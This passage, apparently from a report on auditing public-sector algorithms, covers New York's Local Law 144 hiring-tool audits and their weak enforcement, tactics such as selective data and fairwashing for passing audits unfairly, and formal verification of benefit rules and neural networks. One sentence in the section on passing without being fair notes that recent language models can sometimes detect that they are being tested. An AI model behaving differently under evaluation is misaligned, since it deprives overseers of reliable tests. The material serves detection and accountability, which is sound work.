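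If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that this measure can miss bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the ratio for women at the interview cut-off is 0.11.

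Few employers seem to publish audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sample had hired Cornell University graduates, so it does not represent all employers. The students would also have missed notices that employers send only to applicants, because they didn't apply for jobs.

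### Why silence means nothing

These counts cannot show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies to a tool only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

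Suppose two employers buy the same tool. The first gives the tool's score 40 percent of the weight and interviews and references 30 percent each, so the law covers it. The second gives interviews 40 percent and the score and references 30 percent each, so it needs no audit. Job applicants cannot see these weights. When Wright and colleagues wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them.

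An employer without a published audit may not use a tool the law covers, may not know about the law, may consider itself exempt, or may be withholding an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Suppose 50 of 1,000 employers post an audit. The compliance rate is 100% if only those 50 use a covered tool but 10% if 500 employers do, and the public cannot tell which is true from the 50 reports.

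A better law would require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses software to score or select candidates. Employers claiming an exemption would have to state how much weight they give the software's output. Failing to report would be a violation. Gerchick and colleagues similarly recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place.

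### What the published audits leave out

In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors who had great difficulty getting data from employers and suppliers. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

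Employers do publish some bad results, however. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count, because a single low ratio among dozens is enough to place an audit in the 53 percent.

Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.9, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 of 150, or 30 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If they all advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

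Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The 70 percent figure is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they were distributed like the other applicants, the figure would be 28 percent.

Some audits contain little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets employers pool data from other companies that use the same tool, so an audit may include hardly any data on an employer's own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, which in some audits consisted of randomly generated scores that show nothing about how a tool treats people. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" even where most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that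 auditor had failed a tool.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relies mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's public hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer.

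The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had published an audit, so neither review covers employers that had not published one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why it receives so few complaints. This leaves a large gap, because applicants who never learn that a tool scored them have no reason to complain. Sources also disagree about whether the law lets the department investigate without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, report that it does, while Wright and colleagues had concluded that it does not.

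Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in autumn 2026 Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But as of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of a penalty under Local Law 144.

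### How to pass without being fair

An organisation can deceive even a competent auditor by choosing which data to hand over. Suppose the benefits office wants to hide that its score wrongly flags 12.0 percent of people with correct claims in group B, but only 7.2 percent in group A. It gives the auditor its case files but leaves out 250 of the 570 false flags in group B, which is only 1.25 percent of its 20,000 files. The auditor then counts 320 false flags among 4,500 correct claims in group B, or 7.1 percent, almost the same as the rate in group A.

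An auditor can discover that investigations are missing from an office's files by comparing the files with a record that the office did not prepare for her. For example, the log of outgoing letters might show 2,000 investigations when the files contain only 1,750. Checking that the data look typical is not enough. Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues showed in 2020 that an organisation can choose a sample that appears fair and resembles the full data so closely that statistical checks rarely expose the selection. The auditor should therefore draw her own sample from a complete list, which cryptographic checks can help protect against later changes.

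An organisation can also explain a biased model with a simple rule that looks fair. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named this "fairwashing" in 2019 and showed that a computer can search for such rules.

Suppose a supplier's secret model scores 1,000 people, of whom 100 were born abroad. It flags the 90 people who have moved at least three times, and 10 others, all born abroad, who have moved only twice. The supplier explains that the model "flags people who have moved at least three times", which is correct for 990 of the 1,000 people. An auditor who sees only the explanation's overall accuracy of 99 percent would probably be satisfied. If she checks each group separately, she finds that the explanation is wrong for 10 percent of people born abroad and for nobody else. Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022) based a method for detecting misleading explanations on such differences, which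 were much larger for deliberately misleading explanations than for honest ones.

One person cannot make this comparison alone. Suppose one of the 10 receives a letter stating that the model selected her because she had moved twice. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan (2020) compare a system that gives a false reason to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their race and blames their shoes. They proved that a single explanation from a remote system cannot reveal whether the reason is false, because a system that really did flag everyone who had moved twice could have sent the same letter.

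To refute the letter, she needs to find someone whom the same version of the model did not flag even though they also moved twice. Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer is unlikely to come across such a contradiction. An advice centre that keeps hundreds of clients' letters has a better chance. The letters must also list every fact the model uses. If they give only the "main reasons", the supplier can always attribute the difference to some other fact.

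Finally, a system can behave better during an audit than in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test, and researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road. A supplier that knows an auditor's test cases could correct the outputs for those cases alone. Recent language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes tests a less reliable guide to their behaviour in use. Auditors of a benefits score have the best chance of detecting whether it treats test cases differently if they keep those cases secret, submit them through the same channel as real claims, and compare the results with decisions on real claims.

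### A checklist for reading an audit report

| Ask | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor? | The auditor also helped build the system, or has never published a failure |
| What could the auditor see? | The report does not describe the auditor's access to the model, records and staff |
| Which version and cut-off did the auditor test, and when? | There is no version number, or the office has since changed the cut-off |
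| Who selected the cases? | The organisation supplied them, and nobody compared the totals with another record |
| Are these real cases from this organisation? | The data are invented, or pooled with other users' data in unknown proportions |
| How many people are missing from the group figures? | The report gives no number, or no range of possible results |
| Which groups and errors did the auditor measure? | The measure ignores the cut-off that staff actually use |
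| How large a difference could the test have missed? | The report states only that there was "no significant difference" |
| Did the auditor check the explanations? | The report repeats the supplier's account without comparing it with outputs for each group |
| Could the auditor publish freely? | The client approved the text or published only a summary |
| Who must act on the findings, and by when? | The report says "passed" but names no standard, or lists problems without a deadline |

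## Proving that written rules match the law

An auditor who tests a program on a sample of claims can easily miss a fault that affects only a few people. If people wrote the program's rules, an expert can often prove that the program treats every possible claimant as the law requires. This is the simplest use of formal verification.

### The steps of a proof

1. The expert writes a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. For eligibility rules, this is the statute rewritten as a formula.
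2. She chooses a property, a statement that should be true of every claimant. It could be "the program and the specification always give the same result", or something narrower, such as "the program never refuses anyone for having no address".
3. She turns the program into a formula as well, usually with software.
4. She gives both formulas to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, and asks for a case that breaks the property.
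5. If the solver finds one, this counterexample shows her what is wrong. If it establishes that there is none, she has proved the property.

The standard way to prove that rules meet their requirements is to look for a violation. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) describes the same step for the rules that direct traffic in computer networks.

### A pensioner above the income limit

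Suppose the law grants a heating benefit to anyone whose yearly income is below €15,000 or who draws a minimum pension. A programmer writes:

```
if income >= 15000: refuse
if minimum_pension: approve, reason "pension"
otherwise: approve, reason "income"
```

Someone who checks whether the program deals with pensions will find a line about them. But by the time the program gets to that line, it has already refused everyone with an income of €15,000 or more. (The reported errors in BOSCO, the Spanish electricity program, resemble this one.)

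Let *I* be the person's income in whole euros, and let *P* be true if they draw a minimum pension. The conditions for approval are:

Law: *I* < 15,000 or *P*

Program: *I* < 15,000 and (*P* or not *P*)

Since "*P* or not *P*" is always true, the program's formula simplifies to *I* < 15,000. The expert uses the solver to find values that make one formula true and the other false. It might return *I* = 18,000 and *P* = true. These values could describe a woman with a minimum pension of €11,000 a year and €7,000 in rent from a lodger. She qualifies for the benefit under the law, but the program would reject her claim.

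The programmer repairs the program by moving the pension line to the top:

```
if minimum_pension: approve, reason "pension"
if income < 15000: approve, reason "income"
otherwise: refuse
```

The new formula is *P* or (not *P* and *I* < 15,000). The solver now returns "unsatisfiable", which means that the program and the law give the same result for all values. A reader can check this by hand. The program refuses only people who have no minimum pension and an income of at least €15,000, and the law gives those people nothing. It approves everyone else, and they all qualify under the law because they have a minimum pension or an income below €15,000.

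| Income below €15,000? | Minimum pension? | Law | First program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | No | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| No | Yes | Approve | **Refuse** | Approve |
| No | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The table works as well as a solver for two conditions, but with 30 yes-or-no conditions it would have more than a billion rows. A solver can still check that many cases because it can rule out large blocks of them at once.

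The proof is only as reliable as the solver. A sound verifier never certifies a false statement, and a complete one can settle every statement of the kind it handles. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on using machine-checked law to train legal AI, relies on the solver Z3 and notes that its methods are sound for formulas like the ones above, which involve only adding and comparing numbers.

Solvers sometimes return cases that could not occur, such as a nine-year-old with a retirement pension. The expert can exclude them by assuming, for example, that nobody under 18 draws a pension. This is risky because the proof then doesn't cover anyone under 18 who does, and in many countries orphans receive pensions.

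### Why testing might not find her

As with claimants who have no address, a random sample could easily miss the few people who have both a minimum pension and an income above the limit. A tester could find the error at once by inventing such a claimant, but a programmer who had thought of this case would probably have put the lines in the right order.

*The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) describes how much work thorough testing would take. The French income tax program has several thousand input variables. Testers would need a case for each one, and another for each combination that triggers a particular provision. A lawyer has to work out the correct result of every case by hand, often without being able to see the program.

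The office still needs some tests after the proof, which covers the rule but assumes that the facts are right. The repaired program could refuse the same woman if the pension authority's file arrived late and the office's database listed her as having no pension.

### What no method can decide

Solvers cannot do this for every program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that it is undecidable whether a program will eventually stop, meaning that no method can answer the question for every program. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

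Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will approve a certain claim. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, refusing the claim if the prediction is approval and approving it if the prediction is refusal. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

Eligibility rules usually avoid this problem because they have no open-ended loops, which are instructions repeated until some condition is met. A program without loops runs each line at most once and then stops. It can't use the mischievous programmer's trick, which requires running an entire checker inside the program for as long as the checker takes. Because each line runs at most once, an expert can write the whole program as one finite formula.

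The inputs are also bounded. If incomes are whole numbers from zero to a million euros, the heating benefit has only about two million possible cases, and a computer could try them all. Adding 30 yes-or-no conditions would raise that to about two quadrillion, too many to try one by one. The number is still finite, so the question can in principle be answered, but in practice a solver may run out of time on a large set of rules.

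Some rules repeat a step, such as adding an amount for each child. The programmer can set a maximum of 20 children and write out the step 20 times. The office must then send any larger family to a member of staff and tell readers of the proof that it does so.

### Checking the law against itself

A solver can also find mistakes in rules before anyone has programmed them. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) describes L4, a language for writing legal rules, and uses speed limits as an example. The solver checked whether the rules always give a single limit and found a counterexample in which a car was on a highway on a workday, where one rule allowed 90 and another 130. Testing against the law could not have settled the limit because the rules themselves conflicted, but the drafter can fix this by stating which rule overrides the other.

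*Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* encodes the French income tax calculation in Z3 to derive general facts about it, which could add to economists' studies of how the tax redistributes income. For benefits, it would be useful to check that nobody loses money overall by earning one euro more. Even if a parliament created such a loss on purpose, it should know where the loss occurs.

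### Catala, a language for law

Catala, a programming language from Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, is the best-developed attempt to keep a program close to the statute it implements. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) start from the observation that statutes put the general case first and the exceptions later. For example, American tax law exempts up to $250,000 of profit from the sale of a home, and a later paragraph raises this to $500,000 for some married couples. In most programming languages, the programmer has to rearrange the law so that the program checks the exceptions first, but Catala lets her keep the statute's order and declare which rule is an exception to which.

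She also writes each piece of code beneath the passage of law that it implements. The published code of the French income tax isn't arranged this way. According to *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of France's computing society, only the author of a given line can tell which article of the tax law it implements.

Lawyers and programmers write Catala together. The programmer types, while the lawyer explains the text and reviews the result. In four two-hour sessions, one team translated about 15 percent of the section of American law on home sales, including its most used exceptions. The work is slow because the team has to discuss every situation that could arise, including those the legislature overlooked.

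Merigoux and colleagues also translated the whole calculation of French family benefits, which draws on 27 articles of the social security code. They ran test cases through their program and the government's online simulator and found no differences. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they read its public source code. They found that the simulator wrongly applied the income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, and the maintainers corrected the error.

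The researchers found the error by reading, without a solver. They have proved mathematically that the core steps that turn Catala into ordinary code preserve its meaning. Whether the Catala text matches the law still depends on the people who wrote and reviewed it.

An early experiment suggests that reviewers need more than a brief introduction. Eighteen law students with no programming experience read a Catala version of the American section after a short briefing. The researchers had secretly reversed a sign, so that "at most" became "at least". After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of those seven had spotted the mistake. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging for beginners, but it offers less reassurance to anyone who plans to rely on a lawyer's approval of the code. However, the students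 were French and did not know American tax law.

French housing benefits, which are calculated in six ways, were a harder test. They go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year, according to a presentation by Merigoux (2022). *Experience report* (Merigoux, 2023) describes using Catala to replicate CRISTAL, the official program that calculates the benefits. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a study of the same benefits, had no access to CRISTAL's code, so its researchers rebuilt the calculation and questioned the ministry officials who write the rules. They identified three kinds of choice that programmers make without anyone noticing, which they call imprecision, simplification and invisibilisation. They concluded that errors in the published legal texts are a normal part of the process. If so, a program can match the text exactly and still give a result that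 nobody in the ministry intended.

Catala has since reached version 1.1.0, which adds an editor for test cases and measures how much of a program the tests cover. But its documentation still describes it as a research project whose compiler, which turns Catala into ordinary code, is "yet unstable" and lacks some features. An authority could sensibly use it today to check an existing program, but should be more cautious about using it to pay benefits.

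*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* presents Mlang, an open-source replacement for the old software that turns the French tax authority's income tax rules into a working program. Mlang's developers checked it against the authority's tests, and the authority began moving its live system to Mlang. The tests are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the check.

### AI systems that write proofs

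A solver can check simple eligibility rules by itself. Programs with open-ended loops, or with several parts running at once, usually need a long proof in which someone has to supply the ideas. A small program called a proof checker then tests every step of the proof against the rules of logic. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing such proofs by hand.

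AI has reduced that cost quickly. In 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle wrote machine-checked proofs for five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *Harnessing Code Agents* describes how, by July 2026, researchers were giving whole lemmas, the intermediate results in a large proof, to a general coding tool not specialised for proofs. The AI systems are also getting cheaper to run. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), a team of AI agents spent up to 30.9 percent less than the strongest rival system on problems both could solve.

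In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT verified xv6, a small operating system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's memory, files and devices). The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and was not designed to be verified. AI agents wrote the proofs, and the work took 102 days, including developing the method. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or some 240 for every line of the kernel. The work also uncovered 11 bugs, some of which could crash the system.

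For comparison, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the proof of seL4, a kernel of 8,700 lines, had taken about 20 person-years. The two projects proved different things, and the newer one could build on many years of research, so the difference in effort doesn't measure how much AI contributed. But a reduction this large is hard to explain without AI.

Nobody has to trust the AI or read its 1.6 million lines, because the proof checker has checked them. People do have to read the theorem, the exact statement that the proof establishes. Under one part of it, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a list of permitted errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that this does not guarantee any output. Similarly, if a benefits office's specification requires only that the program never approve an ineligible person, a program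 that refuses everybody would pass. The specification must also require the program to approve everyone who is eligible.

The xv6 result does not show that an authority could have its whole system verified by next year. The two researchers are experts who planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Existing benefits software can also be much larger than xv6. France's family benefits agency has run various benefits on about 6.9 million lines of COBOL, an old programming language, or roughly a thousand times as much code as xv6. Verifying the eligibility rules separately would be more realistic.

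### Someone has to translate the statute

The central weakness of all these proofs is that they start from a formula, while laws are written in ordinary language. If the person who writes the specification misreads the law in the same way as the programmer, the solver will confirm that the program matches the specification. An office that uses AI to write the program, the specification and the proof could get a valid proof of the wrong rule. The proof checker would not catch the error, because it does not compare the specification with the statute.

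Merigoux distinguishes three kinds of ambiguity. Syntactic ambiguity lies in the wording of a sentence, for example when an "and" and an "or" can be grouped in more than one way. Structural ambiguity arises between provisions, as when two articles set different amounts for the same thing. Drafters can fix these two kinds fairly easily by stating what they meant. Conceptual ambiguity is harder to fix because it is often deliberate. A legislature writes "reasonable" so that officials and courts can deal with circumstances it did not foresee.

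Suppose claimants lose their benefit for three months if they leave a job "without reasonable cause". No formula defines "reasonable cause", so the office could make it a yes-or-no input that an official fills in after hearing the claimant. The solver can then prove that the program responds correctly to either answer, but the proof doesn't cover whether officials answer fairly. Alternatively, the office could replace the phrase with something a computer can check, such as a commute of more than 90 minutes. The whole program is then provable, but it applies a rule that parliament never passed, and a man who left his job to care for his dying mother would lose his benefit.

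Merigoux's deeper objection is that a program imposes one reading of the law. A claimant in court can argue for her own interpretation until a judge decides, but a program binds her to its designer's interpretation. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, also examines whether writing legal rules as code weakens the protection that law gives people. Catala's own handbook warns that automating law is not neutral and urges caution about using it for anything other than taxes and social benefits.

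Translation is also laborious, since the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, built a benchmark to measure how well language models translate tax law into Catala. A model could produce a first draft, or a second translation for a solver to compare with the human one. Wherever the two differ, a lawyer should look at the statute again. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, because both may contain the same natural mistake.

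### Disputing the translation

These problems are a good reason to publish the specification. It is usually much shorter than the program, and it shows how the office reads the law. For the heating benefit, the office could list its choices like this:

| Words of the law | How the office reads them | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| "yearly income" | Taxable income in the last calendar year | Someone who lost her job in January |
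| "below €15,000" | Less than 15,000 after rounding to the nearest euro | Someone with €14,999.60, whom the rounding excludes |
| "draws a minimum pension" | Has received at least one payment | Someone whose first payment is late |

The solver would not have found the rounding problem, because the expert had specified incomes as whole numbers. A claimant with an income of €14,999.60 might notice it immediately. She can object by pointing to one line of the table, without understanding the program or the proof. The office should state that the statute prevails wherever it conflicts with the table, so that nobody treats the table as the law.

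Some suppliers disclose less about their systems. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), written by the makers of a commercial eligibility engine, describes how the engine evaluates rules with a solver and traces each result back to the legislation. Such tracing could be very useful to claimants, but the makers offer details of the architecture only under a confidentiality agreement. A city that buys such a product should reserve the right to publish the rules its own staff enter.

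An adviser can use a solver too. Suppose another benefit is open to "students and apprentices under 25", and the office has published this reading:

(student or apprentice) and under 25

She thinks that the age limit applies only to apprentices:

student or (apprentice and under 25)

She asks the solver for a person the two formulas treat differently, and it returns a 27-year-old student. The readings differ only for students aged 25 or over, so she knows which clients to ask about and what to put before a court. The office can run both formulas on last year's claims and find, say, 340 students it refused because of its reading. If the court prefers her reading, the office can change one line, prove that the program meets the new specification, and write to all 340 students.

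## Proving facts about learned models

An adviser can use a solver to compare two readings of a statute because both are formulas. A learned model is also a formula, often a very long one, so an expert can search it for counterexamples in the same way. But no law defines a claim that "deserves investigation", so the expert has no statute to compare the model with. If somebody could write an exact definition, the office would not need a model. The expert therefore has to prove something narrower than full correctness.

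### What an expert can specify

Most of the research concerns three properties. One involves protected attributes, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination.

| Property | Exact statement |
|---|---|
| Robustness: a small change does not flip the result | Every claim whose inputs each differ from this claim's by at most a set amount gets the same result |
| Monotonicity: a higher income never raises the fraud score | If two possible claims differ only in income, the one with the higher income does not get the higher score |
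| Individual fairness: a protected attribute alone never changes the decision | No two possible claims that differ only in, say, sex get different results |

Robustness is usually the easiest property to prove because it concerns only claims close to a given one, whereas the other two must hold for every possible claim.

The benefits office's own formula, 0.2 × house moves + 0.05 × missed appointments, can be checked without a solver. Both weights are positive, so an extra move can never lower a score. Sex is not in the formula, so it cannot change a result by itself. However, the formula is not robust, because one wrongly recorded move adds 0.2. That error could be the only reason for flagging someone who has a move on record and a score above 0.5 but no higher than 0.7. The office could check the address register for those people before it sends an investigator. This check would have spared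 the claimant with the double-counted move, who scored 0.60, the visit.

In a neural network, the same input can raise the score along one path and lower it along another, so the input's effect is much harder to read from the weights.

### A network with two units

Suppose a company offers the office a tiny neural network with two inputs, debt *d* and neighbourhood *n*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two units, or neurons. Each adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero:

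h₁ = max(0, *d* + 0.2*n* − 0.3)

h₂ = max(0, *d* − 0.2*n*)

score = h₁ + h₂

Many real networks consist mostly of such units, called ReLUs (rectified linear units).

A claimant has a debt of 0.6, and the office wants to know whether she could be flagged if she lived somewhere else. A proof covers every value of *n*, whereas testing a thousand values would leave gaps between them.

The simplest method is to work out the lowest and highest value of each unit. As *n* goes from 0 to 1, h₁ goes from 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 to 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, and h₂ lies between 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and 0.6. The score is therefore at least 0.7 and at most 1.1. If the cut-off is 1.2, this proves that she stays below it in every neighbourhood.

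With a cut-off of 1.0, these interval bounds are inconclusive, because the upper bound of 1.1 is above it. But a score of 1.1 is impossible, because the first unit reaches its maximum at *n* = 1 and the second at *n* = 0, and the claimant can't live in both places. The bound is too high because the method treated the two units as if they could vary independently.

The remedy is to keep the terms in *n* instead of replacing them with numbers straight away:

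h₁ = 0.3 + 0.2*n*

h₂ = 0.6 − 0.2*n*

score = 0.9

The terms cancel, so her score is 0.9 wherever she lives, which proves that it stays below 1.0. The best verifiers do something similar on a large scale. They bound each unit's output above and below by weighted sums of the inputs, so that many terms cancel before they compute numerical bounds.

### Dividing the problem into cases

This proof covers only a debt of 0.6. Both units were positive throughout, so the "max" never changed their values. With other debts, a unit can switch off (output zero), which changes the formula for the score.

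Verifiers deal with this by branch-and-bound. They divide the problem into cases, calculate bounds for each, set aside every case that the bounds settle, and divide the others again. For all debts and neighbourhoods from 0 to 1, our network has four cases:

| h₁ | h₂ | Score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2*d* − 0.3 | 1.7 |
| On | Off | *d* + 0.2*n* − 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Off | On | *d* − 0.2*n* | 0.3 |
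| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The score can exceed 1.0 only when both units are on, and the formula for that case does not contain *n*. At a cut-off of 1.0, the network therefore flags everyone with a debt above 0.65 and nobody else, so changing the neighbourhood alone never changes the decision.

At a cut-off of 0.15, the same search finds a counterexample. Someone with a debt of 0.2 scores 0.2 in neighbourhood 0, which is enough for a flag, but only 0.1 in neighbourhood 1. A supplier who states only that its model is "formally verified to be fair" has therefore disclosed almost nothing. A usable statement would be "In version 2, at a cut-off of 1.0, the neighbourhood alone never changes whether we flag a claim, for any debt from 0 to 1."

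A verifier can also divide the range of an input. For the claimant with a debt of 0.6, halving the range of *n* lowers the interval bound from 1.1 to 1.0, which is just enough because the office flags only scores above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.91, the verifier would have to divide the range into 20 pieces. This takes little computation with one input, but halving the range of each of 300 inputs would produce more pieces than any computer could check.

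Interval bounds are sound but not complete, because they can fail to prove a true statement, as they did at 1.0. Branch-and-bound can be complete for ReLU networks if it runs long enough. In practice every tool has a time limit, and an "unknown" result is not evidence for or against the model.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as solving a large family of well-known problems. A method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the network's size would also solve all of those problems efficiently. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. A particular network may still be easy to check.

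### From collision warnings to image recognition

Katz and colleagues built a verifier, also called Reluplex, and tried it on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and advise whether to turn. They were meant to replace a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for the computers on board.

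Each network had 300 ReLUs, so a tool that tried every combination of on and off would have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex delayed splitting the problem into cases by letting a unit's value temporarily break the "max" rule and then repairing it. It split a unit into "on" and "off" cases only if that unit kept needing repairs. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined whether the rest were on or off.

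Katz and colleagues proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Their tool, Reluplex, took about 110 hours to prove another property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also found a case in which a network's advice contradicted the table it was supposed to replace, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

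The researchers decided that one of the failures was acceptable. They had specified that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Thirty-five networks broke this rule because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, but the researchers concluded that they did not need the rule. A counterexample shows that a model does not meet its specification, and people still have to decide which of the two to change.

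Verifiers have improved a lot since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 checks on the aircraft networks within the limit of about two minutes per check. The overall winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of them. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

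The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a great deal between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
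| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some checks on VGGNet-16 changed only one pixel, so most of the network's units could hardly vary. Tight bounds are harder to find for transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, because they multiply calculated values by each other, and the transformers in the competition had only two or three layers.

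The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 checks and received no penalty for a wrong answer. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Good verifiers now take much less work to build, at least for people who know what a verifier has to do.

Verifiers make mistakes. In the competition, the established tool NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and the winner received one. The judges usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks on the vision transformers, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT received full marks because no other tool refuted its proofs, but the result could be a real advance or an undetected bug. The checks' designers had removed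 the cases with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining cases may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also received ten penalties in other parts of the competition.

The organisers' long-term goal is to make every tool output a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then not have to trust the verifier, just as nobody had to trust the AI that wrote the machine-checked proof of the xv6 kernel. Until then, an office that relies on a proof about a network should run at least two unrelated verifiers.

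### Does sex alone ever change the result?

To check individual fairness, an expert gives the solver two copies of the network, with inputs that are identical except for the protected attribute. The solver then searches for a person for whom the copies give different results. This is harder than checking robustness because the solver has to analyze two copies of the network and search over every possible applicant.

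In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) tried to verify individual fairness in 25 networks with between 10 and 318 units. The networks predicted whether bank customers would take out a deposit, whether borrowers were a credit risk, or whether people earned over $50,000. An ordinary solver settled only one of the 25 within 30 hours. Their tool, also called Fairify, divides the possible people into smaller groups, for instance by age and working hours. Within each group, some units never switch on, so the tool can remove them before calling the solver. It settled 19 networks within half an hour each, and all 19 violated individual fairness.

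A network counts as unfair if there is a violation for even one pair of hypothetical people, even if nobody like them ever applies. The verdict therefore doesn't show how widespread violations are. To check credit-risk networks for differences based on sex, Fairify divided the possible borrowers into 201 groups. Two of the networks both count as unfair, although Fairify found violations in 195 groups in one and in only two groups in the other, where it ruled them out in the remaining 199.

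Fairify may also remove units that almost never switch on. Its proof then applies only to the reduced network, so the developer has to deploy that version. An auditor should ask whether the developer did so.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calculates the percentage of inputs for which a model is provably fair, rather than only whether the whole model is fair. The paper illustrates the method with a small hiring network that uses an interview score from 1 to 5, zero to five years of experience, and sex. There are 30 combinations of score and experience, each with a male and a female version. The tool first proves that men and women get the same result in the 12 combinations with a score of 4 or 5, then in the six with a score of 3, which brings the certified share to 60 percent. The remaining combinations include a counterexample in which a woman with a score of 1 and three years of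 experience gets a positive result, but a man with the same record does not. In the researchers' tests, FairQuant often finished in seconds where Fairify ran out of time after 30 minutes.

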